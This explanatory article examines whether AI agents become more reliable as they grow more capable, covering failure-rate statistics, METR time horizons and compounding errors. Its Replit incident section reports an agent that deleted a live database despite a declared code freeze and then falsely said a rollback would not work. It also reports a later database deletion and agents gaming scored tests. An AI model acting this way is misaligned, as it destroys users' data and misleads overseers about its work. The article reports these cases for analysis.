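# Do AI agents become more reliable as they become more capable?

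## What separates a reliable agent from a capable one?

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools over many steps to complete a task. While a chatbot answers a question with text, an agent can run commands, edit files, query a database or fill in a web form, and it chooses each action based on the result of the last one. The model depends on a harness (or scaffold), the software that supplies its tools, memory and instructions. The AI company Anthropic notes in *Demystifying evals for AI agents* that any test of an agent tests the model and the harness together, so a difference in failure rates between two agents may come from either.

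Capability is what an agent can do at least some of the time. Testers usually report it as average success on a set of tasks. Reliability is how dependably the agent does what it should under stated conditions. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides reliability into four parts, none of which an average success rate measures: consistency across repeated attempts, robustness when conditions change, predictability of failures, and limits on the harm that failures cause.

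### What counts as a failure

Computer engineers settled most of the vocabulary for describing reliability long before language models existed. In *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues define a failure as the event in which a system's service departs from correct service. The underlying cause is a fault, such as a programming mistake, which can lie dormant for years before some input triggers it. By their definition, a system can fail even when it meets its written specification, if the specification described the job badly. This matters for agents because people rarely write down everything they want.

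An agent can fail by leaving the task unfinished, delivering a wrong result, or taking a harmful action. An unfinished task is usually the easiest to notice. A wrong result may come with no warning. In Anthropic's example, an agent finishes by saying it has booked a flight, but the airline's database has no reservation. Graders therefore do better to check the database than to rely on the agent's statement.

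An agent can take harmful actions whether or not it completes its task, and the severity of the harm varies enormously. Rabanser and colleagues imagine two file-management agents, each with 80% accuracy. One sometimes puts a file in the wrong folder, while the other has permanently deleted shared documents. Avižienis and colleagues reserve the word "catastrophic" for failures whose harm exceeds the benefit of correct service by orders of magnitude.

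Test failures can be misleading too. Anthropic describes a flight-booking test in which its model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy and reached a better solution for the customer, but was scored as failing. Anthropic also warns that when a leading model fails a task on every one of many attempts, the task itself is usually broken.

### Failures per task and per hour

The simplest failure rate is the share of attempted tasks that end in failure. Its weakness is that it mixes up how error-prone an agent is with how long its tasks are. Software engineers dealt with the same difficulty by counting failures against running time. Musa and Ackerman (1989), in *Quantifying Software Validation*, use failure intensity, the number of failures per hour of execution. If the intensity has a constant value λ, the probability of running for a time τ without failure is

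R = e^(−λτ).

With a constant failure rate (λ) of 0.1 per hour, an agent completes a one-hour job about 90% of the time, a five-hour job 61% and a ten-hour job 37%. Its failure rate per task rises from 10% to 63%, even though its hourly failure rate is the same in all three cases.

The hazard rate is the chance of failing in the next unit of task length, given no failure so far; Tian (2005) defines it formally for a very short interval. A constant hazard rate produces the formula above, but the rate can also rise or fall as a task goes on. For agents, researchers often measure task length by the time a skilled person would need. An agent's time horizon, measured on the same scale, is the length of task it is predicted to complete with a stated probability, such as 50%.

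A failure rate also depends on what people ask the system to do. A system's operational profile is the mix of tasks it is used for and conditions under which it runs. In a telephone service's profile from slides by Musa (1999), answered voice calls without a pager make up 18% of operations, unanswered ones 17% and fax calls 15%, with the remaining operations also listed. Testers who draw their cases in these proportions can expect the failure rate in the laboratory to resemble the one in the field.

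Reliability is classically defined as the probability of operating without failure for a given period under given conditions. Rabanser and colleagues explain why this definition does not carry over directly to general-purpose agents. "Failure" is ambiguous because an agent may reach the right outcome by an unsafe route. Nobody has a full list of the conditions an agent will face, because it may meet web pages, tools and requests that nobody foresaw, and the software and data around it keep changing. They propose measuring what can be measured now and formalising later. That seems reasonable, but it means that a failure rate from a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) holds for that benchmark's mix of tasks and may not hold for anyone's actual work.

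### Two agents with the same score

An agent may succeed at a task on one attempt and fail on the next. Language models normally generate text partly at random, and even with that randomness switched off, small rounding differences in the hardware can make one run differ from another. Benchmarks that record one attempt per task therefore cannot measure reliability, as *Beyond pass@1* (2026) argues.

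Two measures use repeated attempts. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. Yao, Shinn and colleagues introduced pass^k in *τ-bench* (2024), a test of customer-service agents, arguing that customers need consistent treatment, whereas a programmer with a good automatic check may need only one working solution. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) describes pass^k as a measure of consistent success and pass@k as a measure of occasional success.

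To estimate them, testers run each task n times, count the successes c, and ask what share of all possible groups of k runs would have passed:

pass^k = average over tasks of C(c, k) / C(n, k)

pass@k = 1 − average over tasks of C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. Suppose an agent succeeds in four of five runs at a task. Four of the ten possible groups of three runs contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^3 for that task is 0.4. Every group contains at least one success, so the estimate of pass@3 is 1.

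Suppose agent A always solves the same 70 of 100 tasks and always fails the other 30, while agent B has an independent 70% chance of solving each task on every attempt. Both would score about 70% on a benchmark that runs each task once. On a second run, A would pass the same 70 tasks again, but B's result would change on about 42 of the 100.

Agent A gets the same result on every attempt at a given task, so its pass@5 and pass^5 are both 0.70. Agent B's chance of succeeding five times in a row (pass^5) is 0.7^5, or about 0.17. Its chance of failing all five times is 0.3^5, or about 0.002, so its pass@5 is about 0.998.

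| Measure | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average success on one attempt | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| pass@5 | 0.70 | 0.998 |
| pass^5 | 0.70 | 0.17 |
| Outcome consistency | 1.00 | 0.16 |
| Chance that two attempts at a task both fail | 0.30 | 0.09 |

Rabanser and colleagues measure outcome consistency as the average over tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is the success rate on a task. It equals 1 when an agent always succeeds or always fails at each task, and 0 when the agent succeeds half the time at every task. An agent that failed everything would therefore score 1. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) avoids this by defining reliability as success on every repeated run, which would give that agent a 0. The two measures agree about A and B but can disagree in other cases.

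If attempts are independent, A has the highest possible pass^5 and the lowest possible pass@5 of any agent that averages 70%, while B has the lowest possible pass^5 and the highest possible pass@5. An agent that always solves half the tasks and solves each of the rest 40% of the time also averages 70%, and it falls between A and B, with a pass^5 of 0.51 and a pass@5 of 0.96.

Rabanser and colleagues argue that fixed failures like A's are preferable because developers can find the 30 bad tasks, work on them and keep the agent away from them in the meantime. This helps only if someone knows which tasks they are. Whether A is the better agent also depends on the operational profile, which is how often users request each task. If nine in ten of a user's requests are for A's 30 bad tasks, A will fail 90% of the time, while B would fail 30% of the time.

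One objection to this distinction is that enough capability would erase it, since an agent that always succeeds is also perfectly consistent. Rabanser and colleagues accept this for a perfect agent but deny that it helps with an imperfect one. The arithmetic mostly supports them. At an average success rate of 99%, pass^5, the chance of succeeding on all five attempts at a task, cannot fall below 0.95, so agents with that average differ little on it. But pass^100 can be as low as 0.37, and an agent that handles the same kind of request all day will soon reach its hundredth. In *New Paper*, a plain-language post, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan suggest, from judgement rather than measurement, that unsupervised work with high stakes would need 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy before reliability stopped being a separate concern.

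### Why repetition rescues only one of them

Jim Gray's *Why Do Computers Stop and What Can Be Done About It?* (1985) drew a similar contrast between "hard" software bugs, which recur on every retry, and "soft" ones, which depend on passing conditions such as a full disk or the exact timing of two events. When a soft bug stops a program, restarting the program usually works. Gray conjectured that most bugs left in mature software are soft, because testing finds the hard ones.

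Agent B's failures behave like soft bugs. Each attempt has a 70% chance of success regardless of earlier results, so at least one of a few attempts will almost certainly succeed. Agent A's failures are hard, and retrying doesn't help because A still lacks whatever it needs for those 30 tasks, perhaps a piece of knowledge or a tool in its harness.

Retrying makes up for B's failures only if a person or an automatic check can recognise the successful attempt, and if the failed attempts do no lasting damage. Programmers can often run tests on each candidate, but a customer asking for a refund has no such test and wants one answer. A retry also cannot undo a payment that the agent has already sent to the wrong account.

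Repetition is one form of redundancy, which means using more than one system so that the whole survives the failure of one. Gray's example was a pair of discs holding the same data, each rated to run for more than 10,000 hours between failures. The pair loses data only if one disc fails while technicians are still replacing the other. Gray allowed 24 hours for the repair and put the mean time to a double failure at over 1,000 years. (With exactly 10,000 hours per disc the usual formula gives nearer 240 years, still about 200 times the life of a single disc.)

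This gain depends on the systems failing independently, meaning that the failure of one does not change the chance that the other fails. The probability that both fail is then the product of their separate probabilities. Gray noted that real disc failures are not quite independent. Avižienis and colleagues distinguish independent faults from related ones, which have a common cause. Shared faults can defeat a backup entirely. If two copies of A failed independently, both would fail on 9 tasks in 100 (0.3 × 0.3), but both actually fail on 30. For two copies of B, the figure of 9 is correct. On A's 30 bad tasks, the only useful backup is a different agent that can solve some of them.

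### The Replit incident

In July 2025, an agent on Replit, an AI coding platform, deleted a company's live database. Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, had been using the agent to build an application. According to SaaStr's own account, he had used it for more than 100 hours over nine days when it ran destructive commands on the database, which covered 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. It apparently did so after some queries returned no results. Lemkin had declared a freeze on code changes and repeated the instruction eleven times in capital letters.

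After the harmful action, the agent gave a false report. According to Fortune (2025), it told Lemkin that a rollback, which restores an earlier state of the database, would not work. Lemkin tried it anyway and recovered the data. However, *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an entry in the incident monitor of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, describes the loss as permanent, which shows that incident records need checking. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable.

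Rabanser and colleagues cite the case as one of several in which an agent failed in use after its developers had judged it capable. More attempts would not have helped, because a single bad one did the damage. The harness also contributed heavily. Replit had kept development work and live customer data in the same database, so a mistake during development could affect real records. Replit's main fix was to separate the two, and according to its documentation, the agent now reads live data through a read-only copy. Such a change can reduce harmful failures without making the model more capable.

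A single incident cannot establish a failure rate, because nobody has counted the comparable sessions in which no database was lost. The problem also did not end with Replit's repairs. A year later, Antipov (2026) reported in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* that a newer model, Claude Opus 5, had mistaken a live database for a test one and destroyed it, and that backups restored only part of the data.

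### Three linked questions

To test fairly whether failure rates fall as agents become more capable, researchers have to compare agents on similar tasks of similar length, because people tend to give better agents harder work. They also have to separate failures that vanish on a retry from those that persist.

Whether an overlap in two agents' remaining errors suggests a common weakness depends on how much overlap chance alone would produce. Two agents that each fail on 10% of tasks would both fail on 1% if their failures were independent, so an overlap of 5% would point to a common weakness. If each agent failed on 22% of tasks, chance alone would produce an overlap of about 5%.

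How much redundancy helps depends on how often each agent fails and how often they fail on the same tasks. If two agents each fail on 10% of tasks, and always on the same ones, the pair still fails on 10%. If their failures are independent, the pair fails on only 1%, the same rate as two agents that each fail on 1% of tasks but always fail together. A developer who assigns one AI system to catch another's mistakes is relying on low failure rates, separate failures, or both, and needs to know which of these the systems have.

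## Do newer models fail less often, in tests and in use?

METR, a research nonprofit, has compared newer and older agents on largely the same software tasks since March 2025, when *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the time horizon. METR calculates each horizon from a curve of success rates, so a reader can work backwards from it to a failure rate for tasks of any given length, even though most people read METR's chart as a record of capability.

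### How METR measures a time horizon

METR starts with self-contained tasks that a program can score. The set it used for most of 2026 has 228 tasks from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Skilled professionals with about five years' experience on average attempt the tasks first, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents, and METR asks them to work as fast as they can.

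METR ignores failed human attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as a two-hour task. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) puts the typical number of human attempts at about four per task. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid human time and used an expert's figure instead.

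Each agent then attempts every task six separate times, within a limit on time and on the amount of text it generates. Software and human reviewers look for runs in which the agent got a passing score without doing the work, and METR rescores those.

The last step is to fit a curve. If a task takes a person t minutes and p is the agent's chance of completing it, METR assumes that

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t.

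The fraction p / (1 − p) is the odds of success, which are 1 when the agent succeeds half the time and 4 when it succeeds 80% of the time. For a given β, a more capable agent has a higher α. The value of β determines how quickly the odds fall each time the task doubles in length. Setting the odds to 1 gives the 50% horizon, and setting them to 4 (whose natural logarithm is about 1.39) gives the 80% horizon:

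50% horizon = 2^(α/β)

80% horizon = 2^((α − 1.39)/β)

METR originally estimated that GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, according to *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) on the forum LessWrong. The first is about 5.5 times the second, which makes β about 0.57, so each doubling of task length cuts GPT-5's odds of success by about 43%. GPT-5 always solved about a third of the tasks near its 50% horizon and never solved another third, so a 50% horizon doesn't mean that a model has an even chance on every task of that length.

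### The trend at 50% and at 80%

In January 2026 METR revised its tasks and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. The table gives some of the revised figures in order of model release. The last row comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* by Cotra (2026), who works at METR.

| Model | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
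| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The intervals widen because METR was running out of hard tasks. Only 31 of its 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those. In May 2026 it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

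METR then built harder tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. METR's first estimate, for 2019 to 2025, was a doubling every seven months. Part of the difference comes from the choice of tasks. For models released since 2023, the January revision alone shortened the estimated doubling time from 165 days to 131.

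Figures for the 80% horizon are scarcer. METR describes the 50% and 80% trends as very similar and expects horizons at higher success rates to follow them, although it doesn't publish a 99% horizon. The two trends are parallel on a logarithmic chart if the ratio between the horizons stays the same, which happens when β is the same for every agent. Nguyen and Fithian compared METR's original method, which fits a separate β to each agent, with a version that uses one shared β. The shared version did better on 11 of 12 measures, which is decent evidence that the trends are roughly parallel.

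Individual models fit this less neatly. By tdo's figures, o3 had a horizon of 92 minutes at 50% success and 20 minutes at 80%. The 50% horizon grew by about half from o3 to GPT-5, while the 80% horizon grew by only a quarter. METR's confidence intervals are too wide for one pair of models to establish that the 80% trend is falling behind. If GPT-5's ratio between the two horizons still holds, a model with a 50% horizon of 27 hours would have an 80% horizon of about five hours.

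### What a longer horizon does to the failure rate

METR's formula also gives the failure rate on a task of fixed length. With β held at GPT-5's value, the predicted failure rates are:

| Task length | 1-hour horizon | 3-hour horizon | 9-hour horizon | 27-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 24% | 12% | 5% | 2% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 29% | 14% | 6% |
| 8 hours | 84% | 69% | 48% | 27% |

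The best models' 50% horizon grew from about one hour in March 2025 to 27 hours in November 2026. On this calculation, their failure rate on one-hour tasks fell from 50% to about 6%. This roughly eightfold reduction is large, but much smaller than the 27-fold growth in the horizon.

Once failures are rare, each doubling of the horizon cuts the failure rate by about 43%. Reducing it to a tenth takes about four doublings, or 15 months at the current pace. If the trend continued and the curve kept its shape, a failure rate of 6% on one-hour tasks today would fall to roughly 0.6% in early 2028.

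These rates come from a fitted curve, so they are least certain where failures are rare. A few broken tasks hardly affect an estimated failure rate of 50%, but they can easily account for most of a 2% rate.

### Two statistical criticisms

Nguyen and Fithian question the assumption that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for an AI by the same amount. They replaced METR's straight line with a spline, a flexible curve that can be steep in some places and flat in others. Their fuller model also uses item-response theory, the statistics behind standardised school tests, which estimates the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each question together. In this model every task has its own difficulty θ:

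θ = f(log₂ t) + an effect shared by similar tasks + an effect of the single task

Here f is the spline, and the log odds of success are α − βθ. The model also allows the results of repeated runs at the same task to be positively correlated.

Nguyen and Fithian compared the models by leaving out a fifth of the task families at a time, fitting each model to the rest and scoring its predictions for the missing ones. Both of their new models did better than the shared-β curve on all 12 measures. They found that f is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, meaning that a task that takes a person half an hour is only slightly harder for an AI than one that takes two minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore a much smaller achievement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. An agent whose horizon went from 4 to 15 minutes would have shown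 only a small drop in its failure rate at any task length.

This changes the curves mainly for models of the GPT-4 era. For the strongest agents in the data, the old and new curves nearly coincide, and Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth. Their warning matters more for future agents, because tasks longer than about 30 hours may not follow the same line. A horizon that doubles from 30 to 60 hours could therefore bring a large drop in failures or a small one.

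The other criticism concerns the human times, which METR treats as exact. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler, writing on LessWrong, carried the uncertainty in those times through to the horizons. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons themselves were less stable:

- Including the uncertainty in the human times widened the confidence intervals by 14%.
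- Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. People who give up on a task would probably have needed longer than those who finished, so using only the successes makes the tasks look shorter than they are.
- A systematic error as large as the typical difference between one person and another would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

If the true horizon were 2.3 times longer than METR's estimate of 27 hours, the predicted failure rate on one-hour tasks would be about 3%, and if it were 2.3 times shorter, about 12%. Failure rates would still trend downward in both cases. ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have given its harder tasks to more skilled people, which could alter the trend itself, and has asked METR for the data to check.

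The testing software also affects the results. GPT-4o and o3 both scored significantly lower on the same tasks when METR moved to new software. GPT-4o's estimated horizon fell from 9.2 to 6.0 minutes, and o3's fell from 94 to 78 minutes.

### Work that no program can score

METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks. It has also found that their results drop substantially when people judge the whole piece of work and not only whether it passes automatic tests, since a program can pass its tests and still be something no colleague would accept.

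The November update included some tasks that require judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

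One likely reason is that developers train models with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts and is easiest to use where a computer can check the result. Kinniment and colleagues do report improvement on tasks that are hard to score. But an agent's failure rate on METR's software tasks probably understates how often it fails when asked to choose a research direction.

### Success on real work

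AI companies have begun to publish figures from their own staff. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) reports how often agents completed research tasks without help. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23% in March to 46% later in the year, so the failure rate fell from 77% to 54%.

The average hides large differences between kinds of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved checking on training runs, the long computations that produce a new model. They failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs a finished model. Someone who delegates both kinds of work may therefore find that the same model is fairly dependable at one and usually fails at the other.

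An earlier OpenAI report, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026), describes how the company produces such figures. An AI classifier reads the records of researchers' sessions with coding agents, estimates how long a person would have needed for each task and judges whether the agent succeeded. OpenAI leaves out sessions with unclear outcomes. If those sessions failed more often than the rest, the published success rates are too high.

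The September report counts a task as a success even if a person helped. Of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully over six months, more than half needed at least one human intervention. If only unassisted successes counted, the success rate for tasks of that length would be less than half the published rate.

The Remote Labor Index tests agents on real freelance projects that clients had paid for. Evaluators judge whether a client would find the agent's work at least as good as the human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent met this standard on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for its model Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21% each for its Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

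Because the projects stay the same, the rise can't come from users choosing easier work. The improvement looks larger in the success rate than in the failure rate. In 13 months, the best agent's success rate became more than 16 times as high, while its failure rate fell by two-fifths, from 97.5% to 58.7%. A client who needs every project done would still have to redo most of them.

### Why users may see no improvement

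People tend to give better agents harder work. In the table of failure rates above, an agent with a one-hour horizon fails on 24% of 15-minute tasks, and a newer one with a 27-hour horizon fails on 27% of eight-hour tasks. A user who moved from the first agent and the short tasks to the second agent and the long ones would see a slightly higher failure rate, even though the newer agent fails far less often than the older one on tasks of either length.

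An agent's operational profile can thus change because the agent has improved. OpenAI found such a change among its researchers in 2026. In January they used coding agents mostly to write research and infrastructure code. By August they were also using them much more for technical help and for monitoring experiments, and they delegated longer and higher-level tasks more often. OpenAI therefore reports success separately for tasks of different lengths. From January to July, success generally rose at several of those lengths.

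Sorting tasks by length removes only part of the problem, because the mix of work within a length can change too, which can also make agents look better than they are. Suppose agents' success rates stayed at 79% on monitoring tasks and 25% on coding tasks. If monitoring grew from one task in ten to four in ten, the overall success rate would rise from 30% to 47% without any improvement in the agents. OpenAI's researchers did delegate more monitoring during the year, so this may explain some of the rise from 23% to 46%, but the rest of the evidence makes it unlikely to account for all of it.

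The number of failures can also grow while the failure rate falls. Before June 2026, agents at OpenAI ran for fewer hours in total than its research staff worked. By mid-August, they ran 3.1 working days for every day of human work. If a company halves its agents' failure rate and gives them three times as many tasks, its staff will have 50% more failures to deal with.

### The gap between benchmarks and company data

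Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmark horizons are a badly misleading guide to what agents can do at work. He compares 80% horizons estimated from benchmarks with those he derives from data OpenAI and Google published about their internal use. For the same models, the benchmark horizon is 33 times as long as the one from OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as the one from Google's.

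Naam estimates that the leading model at the start of September 2026 had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours on METR's scale, which he puts at 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's. Those ratios imply that agents reached 80% success only on tasks of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend predicts. He thinks benchmark designers favour clear-cut tasks because a program has to score them, and so leave out the messier parts of real work.

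The benchmark side of this comparison is indirect. Naam starts from models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number, and converts them into METR horizons. His result of 26.7 hours at 80% success seems inconsistent with METR's later measurement of up to 27 hours at 50%, since an agent's 80% horizon should be several times shorter than its 50% horizon. METR's new tasks may be harder than its old ones. But if the 80% horizon is nearer five hours, as the ratio between GPT-5's two horizons implies, the gap with OpenAI shrinks from 133 times to about 25, which is still very large.

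OpenAI's figures are also indirect, because a classifier estimates how long each task would take a person. METR times people who are new to a project, and notes that someone who already knows the work would usually be faster. If OpenAI's classifier estimates times for an experienced researcher, a task it rates at 12 minutes might count as an hour on METR's scale. Some of the gap would then come from measuring task length differently.

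Another reply to Naam is that some of the tasks people delegate are impossible. A researcher may ask for a file that doesn't exist, or for an experiment that cannot work. METR tries to remove such tasks from its tests, but people still give them to agents in everyday use. Impossible tasks lower the 80% horizon much more than the 50% horizon. For example, an agent might have a 50% horizon of 27 hours and an 80% horizon of five hours when every task is possible. If 15% of its tasks were impossible, its measured 50% horizon would fall to about 17 hours and its 80% horizon to less than an hour. If 20% were impossible, it could never exceed 80% success, however short the tasks were.

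If between 18% and 19% of tasks were impossible, that alone would lower the agent's 80% horizon to the 12 minutes that Naam's ratio implies for OpenAI. But the same agent would then succeed at about 70% of three-hour tasks, while OpenAI reports 46% for tasks of two to four hours. Impossible tasks could therefore explain much of the gap at 80%, but not all of the shortfall on longer work. Some of that shortfall may arise because OpenAI's researchers use models with shorter horizons than the best that METR tested, and some because their work is messier.

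The slow growth that Naam finds between June and October may also have occurred because researchers kept choosing harder tasks of the same length. The Remote Labor Index avoids this problem, and its scores rose quickly over the past year on work that resembles real jobs. Claude Fable 5.2 scored about twice as high on the index as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which gives some support to another objection Naam discusses, that Anthropic may be well ahead of the companies whose data he used.

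Naam is probably right that nobody should read METR's horizons as the length of job an agent can do reliably in a company. His case that real-world progress is slow is weaker, because his data don't separate changes in the agents from changes in what people ask them to do. A company could test that claim by saving its staff's requests, along with the files and software as they were at the time, and giving each new model the same requests.

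## How does the chance of failure grow with the length of a task?

A longer task gives an agent more chances to go wrong. METR's curves show how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, but not why. The reason matters to anyone who needs an agent to succeed 99 times in 100, because several curves fit METR's results about equally well but give very different estimates of which tasks an agent can do at that success rate.

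### A chain of steps

The simplest explanation treats a task as a chain of n steps. If the agent gets each step right with probability p, regardless of what happened before, and cannot recover from a mistake, its chance of completing the task is p^n. At 99% per step, the agent has a 50% chance of finishing a task of about 69 steps. Raising p to 99.9%, an improvement of less than one percentage point, gives it the same chance on a task ten times as long, about 693 steps.

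Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula round to give the longest task an agent can complete with probability s:

H = ln(s) / ln(p).

Once the success rate per step, p, is close to 1, halving the error rate doubles H, the number of steps a model has a 50% chance of completing without failure. Raising p from 90% to 91% adds less than one step to H, while raising it from 99% to 99.5% adds about 69. Scores on short tests can therefore seem to level off while the length of task that a model can handle keeps growing exponentially.

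By this formula, an agent can complete far fewer steps when it must be highly reliable. An agent that is right 99.9% of the time per step can do only ten steps with a 99% chance of success. To complete 693 steps with the same chance of success, it would have to cut its error rate per step from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 69,000.

Both assumptions can be wrong. Agents notice and repair some of their mistakes, which makes long tasks easier than the formula implies. But a mistake can also make later mistakes more likely, which makes long tasks harder.

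### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

Sinha and colleagues tested this by giving models a dictionary that assigned a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of 100 common five-letter words. In each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The prompt supplied both the knowledge and the plan, so the model only had to carry out the plan.

All but the smallest models got the first step right almost every time. Yet Qwen3-32B, the best of the first group tested, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. Larger models lasted many more turns than smaller ones from the same family, even though both found the single step easy. The models were nearly perfect at looking up and adding when tested on each separately, but they had more trouble when they also had to keep the total up to date.

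Accuracy on individual turns fell as the runs went on, whereas in the simple chain it stays constant. The researchers scored each turn by whether the model had correctly updated its previous total, so an earlier mistake did not automatically make later turns wrong. The likely remaining causes were the growing length of the text and the mistakes in it.

To separate them, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with a made-up history containing a chosen share of errors, and measured its accuracy at turn 100. With an error-free history, larger models did better, and those with more than 200 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) were nearly perfect. As the share of errors rose, accuracy fell, even in the largest models. Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning. They suggest it comes from training models to continue a text in the most likely way, since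 a text full of errors is likely to continue with another error.

The effect disappeared in "thinking" versions of the Qwen3 models, which were trained with reinforcement learning to reason before each answer. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed steady even when every earlier answer was wrong. The training may have directed them more toward correct answers than likely continuations. The software also deleted earlier reasoning from the record, which may have helped them handle each turn independently.

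Other remedies worked less well. Showing a model only its most recent turns helped, but this works only when the task does not depend on earlier turns. Asking models to check their previous answer gave mixed results, and taking a majority vote among several answers helped only slightly.

Thinking also let models carry out far more steps in one turn. When the researchers supplied many words at once and required at least 80% success, GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120. If errors were independent, those lengths would correspond to per-step success rates of about 99.99%, 99.95% and 99.8%, so the three models would look nearly identical on a test of single steps.

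Later studies suggest that reasoning does not fully protect models from being misled by earlier mistakes. *Contextual Drag* (2026) reports that reasoning models still do worse when shown a failed attempt, although the effect is smaller in the leading models. Labelling the attempt as wrong did not generally stop models from making similar errors. In *Pigeonholing* (2026), seven openly available models answered multiple-choice questions after seeing wrong answers, and more than 75% of the wrong answers they gave repeated one they had seen.

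Model size seems to matter in some settings. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) compared small programming models that were given their own failed program with models that started again. Starting again worked better for models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, but the difference disappeared at 7 billion. Adding solved examples from other tasks did no harm, so the failed program was the problem, rather than the extra text.

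Evidence from agents at work is weaker. Sinha and colleagues read other researchers' notes on failed runs in three agent benchmarks and judged that about 20%, 33% and 48% of the failures resembled self-conditioning, though they acknowledge that such judgements are subjective. The arithmetic test also leaves out the lasting effects of an agent's mistakes on the world. If an agent has broken a file, deleting the mistake from its history does not repair the file. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) warns that such cleaning can then backfire.

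### A half-life for agents

Few real tasks come with a count of their steps. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, avoided the problem by measuring length in human time, as METR does. Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human work. If h is the agent's 50% horizon, its chance of completing a task of length t is

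S(t) = 2^(−t/h).

This is the constant hazard rate introduced earlier, with the time a human would need for the task in place of running time. The 50% horizon acts like a half-life, so the chance of success halves each time the task gets longer by one horizon. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a one-hour horizon would complete 25% of two-hour tasks and about 6% of four-hour tasks.

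A natural explanation for the model is that a task consists of many parts and the agent must get all of them right, so its chance of success falls exponentially with the number of parts. The model gives the same chance of success whether someone describes an hour's work as one task or as six ten-minute ones. Ord also pointed out that the model would explain why METR's 50% and 80% horizons had grown at the same rate, since halving the hazard rate doubles both.

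Ord's curve has one adjustable parameter, while METR's has two, and it fitted METR's first results about as well by eye. Under Ord's curve, the 80% horizon is 32% of the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR estimated an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of 25%, which Ord considered close enough given the noise in the data.

People's success rates fell more slowly with task length than a constant hazard would predict. METR's human testers succeeded about half the time on tasks of 1.5 hours and more than 20% of the time at 12 hours. Ord gave the constant-hazard prediction for 12 hours as 6.25%, but his formula gives about 0.4%, so the gap is much larger than he stated. He suggested that people may be better at correcting their mistakes. He also warned that the human results combine people of different ability, which can produce this slower decline even if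 each person has a constant hazard.

### A hazard that seems to fall

Hamilton (2026) tested the constant hazard by fitting a more flexible formula, the Weibull curve, to the same data:

S(t) = exp(−(t/λ)^k).

Here λ is a length of time (earlier it was a failure rate), and k sets the shape of the curve. An agent completes about 37% of tasks of length λ. If k is 1, the hazard is constant and the curve matches Ord's. The hazard rises with length if k is above 1, as it does in a machine that wears out, and falls if k is below 1. At k = 0.6, it falls by about 24% with each doubling of length.

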